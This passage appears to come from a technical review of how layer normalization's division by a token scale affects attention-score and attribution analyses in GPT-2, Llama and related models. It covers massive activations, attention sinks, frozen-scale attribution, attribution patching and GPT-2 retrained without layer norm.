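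Their best-known result, that copy suppression explains 76.9% of what L10H7 does, doesn't depend on the QK table. That experiment used the model's own attention weights and values, with all the real scales. They discarded the contributions of source tokens that the model was not already predicting, and kept only the part of each remaining contribution that lowered the source token's logit. The first step alone preserved 95.2% of the effect. The contrast with 25% and 61% suggests that L10H7 mostly attends to predicted tokens, but that a single unembedding direction is a poor substitute for the query that makes it do so.

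### Large weights in a model without normalization

A table of weights can mislead even in a model without normalization. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2026) describes a one-layer transformer that Anthropic researchers trained with 2.9 million parameters, no normalization and no biases. Each path from one component to another is therefore a fixed product of matrices, and the model's QK and OV tables don't omit any division by a normalization scale.

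In this model, the largest direct weight from the token "IN" to an output promotes "utions". That ending never follows "IN" in the training data, so the weight only makes predictions worse. The researchers attribute such weights to interference, because fitting many connections into a 256-dimensional residual stream also creates some unintended ones. When they removed the 70% of weights that least affected predictions on real text, the loss rose by only about 0.01 nats. Removing the same number of weights chosen by size raised it far more.

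The study's model is much smaller than GPT-2, but the same caution applies to tables that weight every vocabulary entry equally. Many of the tokens that L10H7 fails to suppress in the OV table are function words such as "of", "the" and "to". The table counts each of them once among 50,257 entries, although together they make up a large share of ordinary text. The 78.24% figure from OpenWebText is weighted by how often the head attends to each token, so its gap from the table's 84.70% may come from this weighting rather than from the stand-in or the scale.

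## The first token, whose residual vector is far longer than the rest

An average scale works worst at the first position. In the middle layers of GPT-2, the residual vector there is close to ten times as long as the vectors at other positions, so no single scale fits both. Many heads also give the first token a large share of their attention, so an error in its score changes the whole attention pattern.

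### How the length changes through GPT-2

*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) measures the lengths of residual vectors in GPT-2 medium on 1,000 sequences of up to 512 tokens. In layer 3, the first token's vector grows from about 500 to 3,600, which the paper attributes to attention. The jump comes in layer 2 in GPT-2 small and over layers 7 to 13 in GPT-2 XL. In each model, the vector then stays long until the last few layers, where it shrinks quickly towards its original length.

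The late layers must shorten the first token's vector by adding roughly the negative of what made it long. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern in Llama and Qwen models. Llama 2 7B has 64 blocks if attention layers and MLPs count separately. Block 4 writes the large values, and block 62 writes values of about the same size with the opposite sign. The blocks in between typically add values 100 to 1,000 times smaller to the affected coordinates.

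Other tokens' vectors grow more steadily. In GPT-2 XL they lengthen by about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41, becoming almost five times as long. The ratio of the first token's vector length to theirs therefore changes with depth, so a correction factor measured in one layer won't be accurate in another.

The first token's exact scale is easy to compute. The token can attend only to itself, so its residual vector at every layer depends only on which token it is. Running each of GPT-2's 50,257 vocabulary entries once, as a one-token text, would give every possible scale for this position. If all the texts start with the same end-of-text token, one run is enough. Baroni and colleagues note that end-of-text tokens later in a sequence also have unusually large scales in GPT-2, and those scales depend on the context.

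### Two coordinates that set the scale

A few coordinates hold most of the extra length. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines a "massive activation" as an entry of the residual vector larger than 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median entry. In GPT-2, the paper found such entries only at the first token. Its most detailed figures are for Llama 2 7B, which has them at the first token and at the first period or line break, always in the same two of its 4,096 coordinates.

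The four largest entries listed for that model have magnitudes of 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477. The first two have almost the same ratio as the last two, which suggests that both pairs are the same two coordinates at different tokens. If so, we can work out what RMSNorm does to each token, because the other entries are too small to affect the result.

| | Longer vector | Shorter vector |
|---|---|---|
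| Two largest entries | 2,622 and 1,547 | 802 and 477 |
| Token scale | 47.6 | 14.6 |
| The same entries after division | 55.1 and 32.5 | 55.0 and 32.7 |

One vector is more than three times as long as the other, but dividing makes them nearly identical. A normalized vector in this model has length √4,096 = 64, and these two entries make up almost all of it. In the longer vector, an entry of 0.2, the median size, becomes 0.004 after the division. The division therefore removes nearly everything that distinguishes one first token from another. Sun, Canziani and colleagues confirmed this in Llama 2 7B, where such vectors had varied directions before the block that writes the large values and cosine similarities close to 1 after it.

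A head that reads a nearly constant vector computes a nearly constant key and value. The keys that Sun, Canziani and colleagues examined stayed within one or two dimensions of the head's key space.

Sun, Chen and colleagues also tested whether the model depends on the exact sizes of these entries. They changed the entries at the layer where they first appear in Llama 2 7B and measured perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts text better. Setting the entries to their average values left perplexity on WikiText at 5.47, so the model doesn't depend on their small variations. Setting them to zero made perplexity infinite and cut average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tasks from 68.95% to 36.75%. This suggests that the model needs the constant, but zeroing the two entries also removes most of the token scale, so all the other entries reach later heads at many times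 their usual size. Either change could have caused the collapse.

### What the raw vector predicts

GPT-2 medium has d = 1,024, so a centered vector's scale is its length divided by √1,024 = 32. For the first token this gives 3,600/32 = 112.5. If every other vector has length 400, which fits the reported difference, its scale is 12.5. The average scale over 512 tokens is then 12.7. This average is within 2% of the correct scale for 511 of the tokens, but the first token's scale is almost nine times larger.

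The effect on attention depends on the sign of the first token's score. Suppose a query can attend to the first token and to 100 others, which all have the same score. In both heads below, the first token's true score is 4 higher than that of the others. Each cell in the first three rows gives the number for the first token, then the number for each of the others.

| | Head 1 | Head 2 |
|---|---|---|
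| True scores | 1 and −3 | −1 and −5 |
| Raw QK readings | 1,406 and −469 | −1,406 and −781 |
| Scores with the average scale | 8.7 and −2.9 | −8.7 and −4.8 |
| True attention to the first token | 35% | 35% |
| Attention predicted with the average scale | 99.9% | 0.02% |

Using the average scale multiplies the first token's score by 8.7 and hardly changes the others. The resulting predictions overstate head 1's preference for the first token and miss head 2's completely. In head 2, the first token gets the highest score because its very large scale shrinks its negative score to nearly zero.

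Measurements on other models look more like head 1. In Llama 2 7B, Sun, Chen and colleagues found slightly positive average scores for tokens with massive activations and many negative ones for other tokens. *House of Cards* (2024) describes the same pattern in terms of angles, with queries tending to point towards these tokens' keys and away from the other keys.

In a short prompt, the first token also distorts the average scale enough to make the scores between ordinary tokens wrong. With 16 tokens, the average scale in this example is 18.75, and those scores come out at 44% of their true size. Leaving the first position out of the average corrects them, but not the scores that involve the first token.

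A better method is to record the first token's normalized vector, u_1, and apply the folded weights to that. Apart from the terms that cancel in the softmax, its score is

√d_h s_i1 = (W̃_Q x_i / σ_i + b̃_Q)ᵀ W̃_K u_1.

Because u_1 is nearly the same in every text, W̃_K u_1 is close to a fixed vector for each head. The score then depends on how well the current query matches that vector, and only the query's scale still has to be measured.

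### Attention weight and output size

An attention sink is a position that receives a lot of attention but contributes little to the head's output. Attention weights alone can't show the second part. Kobayashi and colleagues addressed this in 2020 with norm-based analysis, which multiplies each attention weight by the length of the vector that the head would copy:

contribution of token j = a_ij ‖W_O (W_V z_j + b_V)‖.

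The measure was developed on BERT, an older language model whose heads often attend to the marker between two sentences. By this measure, the marker contributed much less than its attention weights suggested.

The first token in Llama 3 8B behaves similarly. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) found in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* that its residual vector is much longer than those of other tokens, but its keys and values are much shorter. The division in layer normalization explains only why the extra length disappears, so the key and value matrices, with γ folded in, must make the first token's keys and values shorter than the others. The token still gets high attention scores because the angle between its key and the queries is small enough to make up for the short key.

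To see how the token scale affects the measure, suppose the first token gets 60% of the attention and its copied vector has length 0.5, while another token gets 10% and its copied vector has length 6. Both lengths already include division by the true scales from the GPT-2 medium example.

| Measure | First token | Other token |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Norm-based, true scales | 0.60 × 0.5 = 0.30 | 0.10 × 6 = 0.60 |
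| Norm-based, average scale | 0.60 × 4.4 = 2.7 | 0.10 × 5.9 = 0.59 |

The first token contributes half as much as the other token when the analysis uses their true scales, but appears to contribute over four times as much when it uses an average scale, and the analysis then no longer detects the sink. BERT did not have this problem because it normalizes after each layer, so its heads receive vectors that are already the right size, whereas in GPT-2 the researcher has to include the division.

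The result also depends on where the value bias is stored. Suppose a head attends only to the first token, its value bias writes the constant (2, 0), and the rest of its output is (−2, 0). In the original weights these cancel, so the first token's contribution is 0 and the head appears to write nothing. After TransformerLens moves the bias into the layer's output bias, the first token's contribution has length 2, and the head appears to cancel a constant that the layer adds anyway. A norm-based result for a GPT-2 sink is therefore hard to interpret unless the researcher says which weights were used.

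An attention sink with a short value vector still affects the head's output, because it reduces the weights on other tokens and so shrinks what the head copies from them. If the first token gets 60% of the attention, blocking attention to it would multiply every other token's weight by 1/0.4 = 2.5.

Gu and colleagues compare the sink to a bias on the keys that stores spare attention and adds nothing informative to the values. Sun, Chen and colleagues think it also acts as a bias on the output. In Llama 2 7B, they found that the tokens with massive activations added nearly the same vector at every later position, and a very similar one across prompts. The two descriptions are compatible if that vector is short but not zero.

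### What makes the vector long

Attention causes the jump in GPT-2 medium, but in Llama and Qwen models Sun, Canziani and colleagues trace it mainly to one or two early MLPs. These MLPs multiply two linear readings of their normalized input. For a coordinate that becomes very large, they found that the output is approximately

λ (s · z)² = λ d cos² θ,

where z is the normalized input, s is a direction of length 1, θ is the angle between them, and λ is a large number specific to the coordinate. The length of the incoming residual vector has no effect, since normalization has already set it to √d. A token whose vector points along s gets the full value, λd, and one at 60 degrees gets a quarter of it. All the affected coordinates share nearly the same s, which explains why they become large together and in fixed proportions.

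The first token reaches this direction because it attends only to itself. Its attention weight on itself is 1 in every head, so each attention layer applies the same linear map to its normalized vector whatever the text. In the seven models that Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested, at least 98% of vocabulary entries developed massive activations when placed first. The exceptions were mostly rare characters whose embeddings had barely changed in training.

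Two other papers also look for the cause of massive activations in a single place. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) links their sudden appearance to the normalization and weights of one layer, after which their direction stays stable. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that they appear once one coordinate of the vector entering one MLP passes a certain value. It also argues that an explanation proposed earlier in 2026 holds for only a few models.

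The details may well differ between models, since no particular component seems to be necessary. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained Llama-style models from scratch with different kinds of blocks. The largest activation was 3,818 in the standard model and still reached 637 in one that had only attention layers, where it built up gradually. GPT-2 medium's jump through attention therefore doesn't contradict the results for Llama.

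### Sinks without a long vector

Researchers disagree about whether normalization causes attention sinks, partly because the word can refer either to layer normalization or to the softmax.

Evidence that the softmax contributes to sinks comes from experiments that change the attention formula. The softmax makes a head's attention weights sum to 1 even when no earlier token is useful, and a sink can take that weight. Gu and colleagues trained models that instead pass each score through a sigmoid function, without making the weights sum to 1, and no sinks appeared in models of up to 1 billion parameters. Sun, Chen and colleagues kept the softmax but gave each head of a GPT-2 model an extra learned key and value, unconnected to any token. Most of the attention went to the extra key, and the massive activations disappeared with no loss in performance. The massive activations remained when the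 added key and value were fixed at zero, so a place to put spare attention was not enough by itself to remove them.

To test the role of layer normalization, Baroni and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 with a fixed number in place of σ(x) in every layer norm. In GPT-2 medium, the length of the first token's vector then stayed between about 300 and 500 in all layers. Their training included a term that rewarded equal scales across positions, but they saw the same change in length without it. The share of heads that gave the first token at least 30% of their attention fell only from 55.3% to 45.3%. The slides for a later version of the work, Baroni, Khara and colleagues' *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, summarize the result as "First-position token no longer special", which is true of the vector's length but not of the attention the token receives.

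The fine-tuned model started from one that already had sinks, so it is evidence only that sinks can survive without a long vector. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch, so their results are evidence on whether sinks form without one. The sink figures below are the percentage of heads whose average attention to the first token exceeds a threshold.

| Model | Heads with a sink | Largest activation |
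|---|---|---|
| Standard, with RMSNorm before each block | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Second RMSNorm on each block's output | 44.7% | 520 |
| An S-shaped function of each entry instead of RMSNorm | 61.0% | 153 |
| Standard, with an input-dependent gate on each head | 6.4% | 186 |
| Standard, trained only on predictions with long contexts | 13.0% | 38,470 |

All five models predicted text about equally well. The third doesn't divide by a token scale, yet it formed more sinks than the standard model. In the last, the largest activation was ten times that of the standard model, but most of the sinks were gone. Long vectors and sinks can therefore occur separately. The gate, which lets the model turn a head down directly, removed most of both, as we would expect if heads use sinks for that purpose.

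Layer normalization thus seems to determine how a standard model makes a sink, rather than whether it has one. The division turns a very long vector into a reliable constant, which the model learns to use. Without the division, the model learns another way to mark the first token. Sun, Canziani and colleagues draw much the same conclusion and call the link between very long vectors and sinks incidental.

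### Which tokens to check in other models

Massive activations and attention sinks are well established in models other than GPT-2. Sun, Chen and colleagues found massive activations in the Llama, Mistral, Falcon, MPT, OPT and Phi families, among others, but the tokens where they occur vary between models.

| Where massive activations occur | Models |
|---|---|
| First token only | GPT-2, MPT, Llama 2 13B |
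| First token and first period or line break | Llama 2 7B |
| First token, punctuation and some common words | Llama 2 70B, Mistral 7B, Falcon 40B, Phi-2 |

Treating the first position separately is therefore reasonable in GPT-2, but in Mistral 7B it would miss other tokens with extreme scales. Recording σ(x) at every position on a few texts would reveal them.

The first token's residual vector isn't always longer than the rest. Gu and colleagues gave models texts made of one token repeated 64 times. The share of heads with a sink at the first position fell from 97% to zero in Mistral 7B and from 99% to zero in Llama 3 8B. These models don't add position vectors to their embeddings, so a run of identical tokens at the start produces identical residual vectors, all with massive activations, and attention spreads across them. GPT-2 XL, which does add position vectors, still had sinks in 62%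 of its heads, compared with 77% on ordinary text.

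## Crediting an attention score to earlier components with the scale held fixed

A researcher who measures σ(x) at every position of a text doesn't need an average scale, so tokens with an extreme scale, such as GPT-2's first, cause no difficulty. With the measured scales, the researcher can also split a head's attention score among the components that wrote to the query's and key's residual vectors, which helps explain why the head attended where it did. The split is exact for that text, but it doesn't predict what the head would do if the researcher removed one of those components, because the removal would change σ(x).

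### An exact split

We can write the query's residual vector as a sum of components c_1, c_2 and so on, and the key's as a sum of e_1, e_2 and so on. With the measured scales σ_i and σ_j, the QK term of the score is

x_iᵀ W̃_QK x_j / (σ_i σ_j) = Σ_a Σ_b c_aᵀ W̃_QK e_b / (σ_i σ_j).

Each pair of components gets one number, and the numbers add up to the QK term. The key-only term splits into one number for each component of the key, b̃_Qᵀ W̃_K e_b / σ_j. A head in layer 10 of GPT-2 small reads 132 components at each position, not counting constant biases, so a single score has 17,424 pairs.

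These numbers differ from the effects of removing the components, because every component also helps to set the divisor σ_j. A component that the head doesn't read gets no credit, but removing it would change σ_j and, with it, every other component's contribution at that position.

### The error when a component disappears

Suppose we remove a component c from x. With a frozen scale, the normalized vector becomes C(x − c)/σ(x), but the model would compute C(x − c)/σ(x − c). Both point in the same direction. Their lengths differ by the factor

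g = σ(x) / σ(x − c),

which is how much the removal multiplies the gain, 1/σ(x). To calculate it, let p = σ(c)²/σ(x)² be the size of the component's variance relative to the total, and let q = cov(x, c)/σ(x)². Expanding σ(x − c)² gives

g = 1/√(1 + p − 2q).

If c is uncorrelated with the rest of x, then q = p and the formula becomes 1/√(1 − p).

| Share of variance, p | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
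| Gain multiplied by | 1.005 | 1.05 | 1.41 | 3.16 |

Correlation can change these values considerably. In the earlier example, the sum of a = (9, 3, 1, −5) and b = (3, 9, −5, 1) has a token scale of 8. Removing b leaves a scale of 5, so g = 1.6. With p = 0.39, the formula for uncorrelated components would give g = 1.28. The actual value is higher because a and b are positively correlated, which makes q 0.5. If a component partly cancels the others, q is smaller than p. If q is less than p/2, removing the component raises σ(x), so g is less than 1.

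The first token is again an extreme case. In GPT-2 medium, removing what layer 3 writes there would multiply the gain by about 7.

Replacing a component changes the scale less than deleting it does if the replacement has a similar size and a similar correlation with the rest. Otherwise the same problem arises. For example, replacing an uncorrelated component that has 10% of the variance with another uncorrelated component that has three times as much raises the total variance by 20% and lowers the gain by 9%.

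For a fixed query, let s be the part of a key's score that depends on the key, including the key-only term, and let s_c be the share of s credited to component c. If c is removed from the key's residual vector, the frozen scale gives s − s_c, but the model gives g(s − s_c), where g is the factor by which layer normalization rescales what remains of the vector. If c is removed from the query's residual vector instead, g multiplies the remaining QK term by the same amount for every key. Freezing the scale then misstates how sharp the attention is, but it preserves the order of the keys if there is no key-only term.

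This analysis covers only the direct effect of c. In a running model, changing c's output would also change the outputs of components between c and the head.

### What the first-order expansion adds

The first-order expansion also accounts for the change in σ(x). Write x̂ = Cx/σ(x) for the centered vector divided by its scale. A small change dx alters σ(x) by x̂ᵀdx/d, so the quotient rule gives the derivative of the first two steps of layer norm:

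(1/σ(x)) (C − x̂x̂ᵀ/d).

The first term is the frozen scale. The second term subtracts the part of a change that points along x̂, which the matrix x̂x̂ᵀ/d picks out because x̂ has length √d. That part only lengthens or shortens the centered vector, and dividing by the scale undoes it.

When c is removed, the expansion predicts (1 + q)x̂ − Cc/σ(x), so the predicted score is (1 + q)s − s_c. The table compares the predictions for removing b from a + b.

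| Calculation | Normalized vector after removal | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen scale | (0.875, 0.125, −0.125, −0.875) | 1.25 |
| First-order expansion | (1.375, 0.625, −0.625, −1.375) | 2.14 |
| Model | (1.4, 0.2, −0.2, −1.4) | 2 |

The frozen scale gives exactly the right direction but makes the vector 37.5% too short. The first-order expansion is off by 7% in length and 16 degrees in direction, and both errors shrink toward zero as the change gets smaller.

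The first-order expansion can't replace the frozen scale when splitting a score among earlier components. Multiplying the derivative by x gives zero, so credits calculated this way add up to zero, whatever the score is.

### From the score to the attention weight

Replacing the softmax with its derivative, in addition to holding the scale fixed, can introduce a separate error. Suppose key A scores 4 and key B scores 2, so A gets 88% of the attention. One component at A is credited with 1 of the 4 points, accounts for half of the variance there and is uncorrelated with the rest. The table shows the effect of removing it.

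| Scale after the removal | Score of A | Attention to A | Attention to A, with a linearized softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 3 | 73% | 78% |
| First-order | 5 | 95% | 99% |
| Actual | 4.24 | 90% | 91% |

Deleting the component lowers attention to A if the scale is frozen. In the model, deleting it raises attention to A, because the change in scale turns the remaining 3 points into 4.24. The component therefore receives positive credit even though removing it increases attention to A. Most of the error here comes from layer norm, since linearizing the softmax changes each result by only a few percentage points.

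The opposite happens when the head attends almost entirely to one key. Suppose A scores 10 and B scores 2, so A gets 99.97% of the attention, and an uncorrelated component with 5% of the variance supplies 9 of A's 10 points. Removing that component reduces attention to A to 27%, both with the frozen scale and in the model. A linearized softmax would give 99.7% even with the correct score, because the softmax is nearly flat at the starting point, although attention drops steeply as A's score falls further.

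In this case, the first-order scale is worse than the frozen one, giving 38% with an exact softmax. The frozen scale's error is (g − 1)(s − s_c), which is small when the removed component supplied most of the score. The first-order expansion adds q times the original score, including the 9 points just removed, so the expansion is safer for small changes than for deleting the main cause of a head's attention.

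### Feature pairs in a model that plays Othello

Holding the scale fixed also makes it possible to split a score among pieces smaller than heads and MLPs. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* does this in a six-layer transformer with 1.2 million parameters, trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. A sparse autoencoder expresses the output of each attention layer and MLP as a weighted sum of learned vectors, called features. Many features represent simple facts, such as which square a player has just used or whose piece is on it.

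The study treats σ(x) as a constant and multiplies out the QK matrix for every pair of a query feature and a key feature. One head in the second layer attends to the opponent's moves. The largest contributions to its score from move 14 to move 13 involved position vectors and early features indicating that Black had made one move and White the other. To trace a head's output, the study also holds the attention weights constant.

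It presents this as an alternative to patching, in which a researcher changes an activation and reruns part of the model. Splitting measured values takes less compute and doesn't put the model in a state that no real game would produce. According to the study, its splits of attention scores and head outputs should match direct patching, where only the layer in question runs again, because both are linear. They do match if the rerun keeps the old σ(x), but they differ by the factor g if it calculates a new one.

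The difference is probably small for a single feature. About 1,000 features are active at each position, and the q values of everything in a residual vector add up to 1, so a typical feature has a q of around 0.001. The difference would be much larger for a group of features that together hold half the variance.

The study compared its attributions with direct patching for MLPs, which need a separate approximation for their activation function, but not for attention scores. For each of 180 MLP features, it identified the five most important inputs by each method. The overlap between the two lists, measured as shared inputs divided by all inputs on either list, averaged 0.68. The study also acknowledges that explaining each score separately leaves out how keys compete in the softmax.

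### What Anthropic's attribution graphs hold fixed

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) provides more evidence on the frozen scale. It uses attribution graphs to describe how Anthropic's models compute an answer. The nodes of a graph are features, and each edge is one feature's contribution to another. The features for the MLPs come from a cross-layer transcoder, a network trained to imitate the MLPs' outputs using features that are mostly inactive.

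For each prompt, the attribution graph is computed with three things fixed at their measured values: the attention weights, the normalization denominators and the transcoder's errors in approximating the MLPs. Each feature's total input is then exactly the sum of its incoming edges, and the final outputs match the original model's. The graph doesn't explain attention scores, because the attention weights are fixed, but it uses the same fixed normalization scale as crediting a score to earlier components.

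This exact match doesn't guarantee the right response to a change, so Ameisen and colleagues tested the response separately. On 20 prompts, they removed each feature in turn and measured the change in later features. The size of the change had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence calculated from the graph.

They then perturbed the frozen model and the original in the same way. One layer later, the changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. The disagreement grew over further layers, much more in the size of the changes than in their direction. They suspect the missing normalization denominators may be the reason.

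This explanation fits the algebra, because freezing σ(x) at a single layer norm produces an error in length only. It is probably incomplete, because the errors in size were worse for larger transcoders even though the denominators were frozen at every size. The transcoder's own mistakes could also contribute. Since the attention weights were kept fixed in the original model too, the test provides no evidence about how well a frozen scale predicts attention.

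With the denominators frozen, the graph also has no edge for the effect of a component whose output the head doesn't read. That output can still raise σ(x), which weakens everything else in the stream. This effect could be substantial in the 18-layer model studied, where residual vectors grow from layer to layer.

### QK attributions

Some of the graphs were useless because they left out attention scores. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally", and the graph shows only that the model copied the earlier "Sally". Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) added attention scores to the graphs in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. They trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer, then split each score into products of a query feature and a key feature, plus terms for biases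 and for what the autoencoders miss.

In a model with normalization, the method first passes each feature vector through a "linearization of the normalization layer". The paper doesn't specify whether this means freezing the scale or taking a derivative, but it states that the terms add up to the attention score. With a derivative, the features, biases and errors on either side would together contribute zero, and a separate constant would have to supply the whole score. The description therefore makes sense only with a frozen scale. This step doesn't freeze the attention weights, because the method explains the scores that produce them.

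For the heads that copy "Sally", one important pair has a feature for the names of aunts and uncles on both the query and key sides. In a multiple-choice example, the query's bias term raises the score of any token with a "correct answer" feature. This contribution resembles the key-only term.

Kamath and colleagues checked these explanations by strengthening or weakening features inside the QK calculation of selected heads. When they removed the aunt-and-uncle features from the key for "Sally", the model stopped repeating the name and predicted common aunt names instead. They had to remove the features in 3–10% of all heads, apparently because other heads compensated. When they froze the attention patterns of the remaining heads, they needed to change fewer than half as many.

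These experiments are good evidence that the features matter and that their credits have the right sign. They don't test whether a feature with twice the credit has twice the effect, which is where freezing the scale would be most likely to cause errors.

A second calculation, called head loadings, measures how much each head contributes to an edge in the graph. The published formula multiplies the attention weight by the OV matrix and the two features, without dividing by the source token's scale. This omission doesn't affect the ranking of heads for a single edge, because all of them are in the same layer and read the same source vector. Comparing edges from different tokens requires dividing by each source token's scale.

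Another option is to split the query. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) divides a score among features in query space, where the score is linear, and can also report how much of the score the features leave unexplained. This doesn't require assuming that σ(x) is fixed, because the head computes the query after normalization. Tracing the features back to particular heads and MLPs would require that assumption again.

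None of these decompositions shows by itself why one key scored higher than another. For that, one can decompose the difference between two keys' scores, or between one key's score and the average of the rest. This difference is still a sum over components, as long as each key's components are divided by that key's own scale. *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025) approaches the question by looking for low-dimensional features that some components write and a head reads when it attends to a token.

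### Attribution patching

Researchers often use activation patching to learn what a component does, rather than how much of a score to credit to it. They run the model on two similar prompts, such as two questions with different answers, copy one activation from the second run into the first, and measure how the prediction changes. This uses the model's real layer norms and softmax, but each activation requires a separate run. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion neuron activations for a prompt of 1,024 tokens in Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters.

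Attribution patching, which Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, developed while at Anthropic, estimates all these effects at once from gradients:

estimated effect = (n_second − n_first)ᵀ ∂L/∂n.

Here n is the activation in each run, L is the measure of the prediction, and the gradient comes from the first run. The calculation takes two forward passes and one backward pass. An ordinary gradient includes the change in σ(x), so attribution patching uses the first-order expansion at every layer norm rather than a frozen scale. It also linearizes the softmax, so it has both kinds of error in the earlier table.

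Kramár and colleagues compared its ranking of components with the ranking from activation patching in Pythia-12B. Many important queries and keys received very low estimates, especially where patching would have changed the attention weights a lot. The researchers attribute these misses to saturated attention, as in the example where the linearized softmax left attention at 99.7% instead of 27%.

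The improved method, AtP*, recalculates the softmax with the replaced query or key. It then multiplies the actual change in each attention weight by the gradient with respect to that weight. The extra compute is less than two forward passes for all queries and keys together. In the paper's test on Pythia, this removed most of the misses among attention components.

The correction also doesn't approximate σ(x) in the layer norm just before the head, because the replaced query or key already includes the division by σ(x) from its own run. But it applies only when the replaced activation is a query or a key. For an earlier head or MLP that affects attention by writing to the residual stream, AtP* still relies on the derivatives of both layer norm and the softmax.

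AtP* also addresses misses due to cancellation. Suppose a component changes the prediction by 1 directly and by −0.9 through later layers, for a true total of 0.1. If the gradient overestimates the size of the second effect by 11%, the estimated total is 0.001, and the component looks unimportant. Kramár and colleagues attribute these errors to nonlinearities such as the softmax, and changes in σ(x) could cause them as well. They repeat the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and average the absolute values of the estimates, because an accidental cancellation rarely occurs in all of them.

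They recommend attribution patching as a filter. A researcher ranks the components by their estimates, then runs activation patching on the top ones, which corrects the gradient's overestimates. Underestimated components can still be missing from the top of the list, so the researcher also patches random groups of the remaining components to put a statistical limit on what the ranking missed. Layer norm may not be the main source of these errors, since Baroni and colleagues found that removing it from GPT-2 small did not make attribution patching more accurate.

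## GPT-2 retrained without layer norm

Removing layer norm from GPT-2 is the most direct test of how much the division by σ(x) matters. Heimersheim replaced σ(x) with a fixed number throughout GPT-2 small while continuing to train it, and Baroni and colleagues extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2. Every layer norm in the resulting models is an affine map, which can be folded completely into the weights. The folded QK and OV matrices give exact attention scores and head outputs, apart from the fixed divisors and the bias terms. The original models' heads may work differently, because the extra training changed the weights.

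### Removing one layer norm at a time

The replacement for each layer norm uses an average scale, σ̄:

LN(x) → diag(γ) C x / σ̄ + β.

Heimersheim calculated the averages from 16 OpenWebText prompts. Holding the scale constant in every layer norm at once broke the model irreparably, with a loss far above 20 or a numerical failure. The loss is the average negative log probability the model gives to the actual next token. Giving all 50,257 tokens the same probability would produce a loss of only 10.8.

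The model recovered when the layer norms disappeared gradually, with some training after each removal. GPT-2 uses one layer norm for a layer's queries, keys and values, but Heimersheim split it in two so that the values could keep the real division for longer. The order was:

1. the inputs to the MLPs, from the first layer to the last;
2. the inputs to the queries and keys (QK inputs);
3. the inputs to the values (V inputs);
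4. the input to the unembedding.

Heimersheim gave the first token its own, larger fixed scale at every layer norm because its residual vector is so long. End-of-text tokens also used this scale, but only at the V inputs. Heimersheim removed these exceptions at the end, leaving one scale for all tokens.

The best run took 1,200 steps of 491,520 tokens each, or about 590 million tokens. The control had the same amount of training with its layer norms intact.

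| GPT-2 small | Loss on OpenWebText | Loss on the Pile | HellaSwag accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.095 | 2.856 | 29.56% |
| Fine-tuned control | 2.966 | 2.850 | 30.01% |
| Without layer norm | 3.000 | 2.900 | 29.51% |

On OpenWebText, the model without layer norm has a lower loss than the original, but only because it had extra training on similar text. Its loss is higher than the control's by 0.034 on OpenWebText and by 0.050 on the Pile, a more varied collection of text. Heimersheim estimates that a loss increase of 0.05 is equivalent to shrinking the model from 117 million parameters to 93 million.

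The HellaSwag result is weaker evidence of how much removing layer norm hurts the model. In this test, a model chooses the most plausible of four endings, so guessing would score 25%. GPT-2 small scores only about five points above that with or without layer norm, which leaves little room for a difference to appear.

### Extending the method to GPT-2 XL

The original procedure worked on GPT-2 medium, but gradients exploded on GPT-2 large and XL. Baroni and colleagues also found a bug in how the procedure handled the first position. Fixing it made training smoother, but when they then stopped treating the first token specially, the loss almost always spiked and the model couldn't recover.

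Baroni and colleagues therefore changed how the method sets the fixed scale. They recalculated each layer norm's average during training, since it drifts as the model adapts, and fixed it only when they removed that layer norm. For the two larger models they used a running average over batches.

They also added an auxiliary loss that encourages all tokens to have the same scale:

L_aux = λ × average of (σ(x) − σ̂)² over all tokens.

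The target σ̂ is the average scale of all tokens except first tokens and end-of-text tokens. The auxiliary loss still includes those tokens, so it mostly affects them. If the tokens in a text have scales of 100, 10, 12 and 14, the target is 12, and the first token contributes 88² = 7,744 of the 7,752 in squared differences. The loss applies only at the final layer norm, with λ between 0.01 and 0.1 depending on the model.

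The table gives the training steps at which they removed each group of layer norms. A step contains about half a million tokens.

| Model | MLP inputs | QK inputs | V inputs | Final | Total steps | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 20–42 | 44–66 | 68–101 | 104 | 300 | 157 million |
| Medium | 20–66 | 68–114 | 116–185 | 188 | 500 | 259 million |
| Large | 30–170 | 174–314 | 318–528 | 534 | 600 | 310 million |
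| XL | 50–238 | 242–430 | 434–716 | 722 | 800 | 413 million |

GPT-2 XL has 12 times as many parameters as GPT-2 small but needed only 2.6 times as many tokens. The whole XL run took 26 GPU-hours, compared with 14 for its control.

Baroni and colleagues measured the loss on OpenWebText and on a version of the Pile filtered to exclude texts with tokens that never occur in OpenWebText, such as tabs.

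| Model | OpenWebText: control | OpenWebText: no layer norm | Gap | Filtered Pile: control | Filtered Pile: no layer norm | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3.013 | 3.080 | 0.067 | 2.811 | 2.876 | 0.065 |
| Medium | 2.739 | 2.764 | 0.025 | 2.572 | 2.635 | 0.063 |
| Large | 2.624 | 2.638 | 0.014 | 2.507 | 2.516 | 0.009 |
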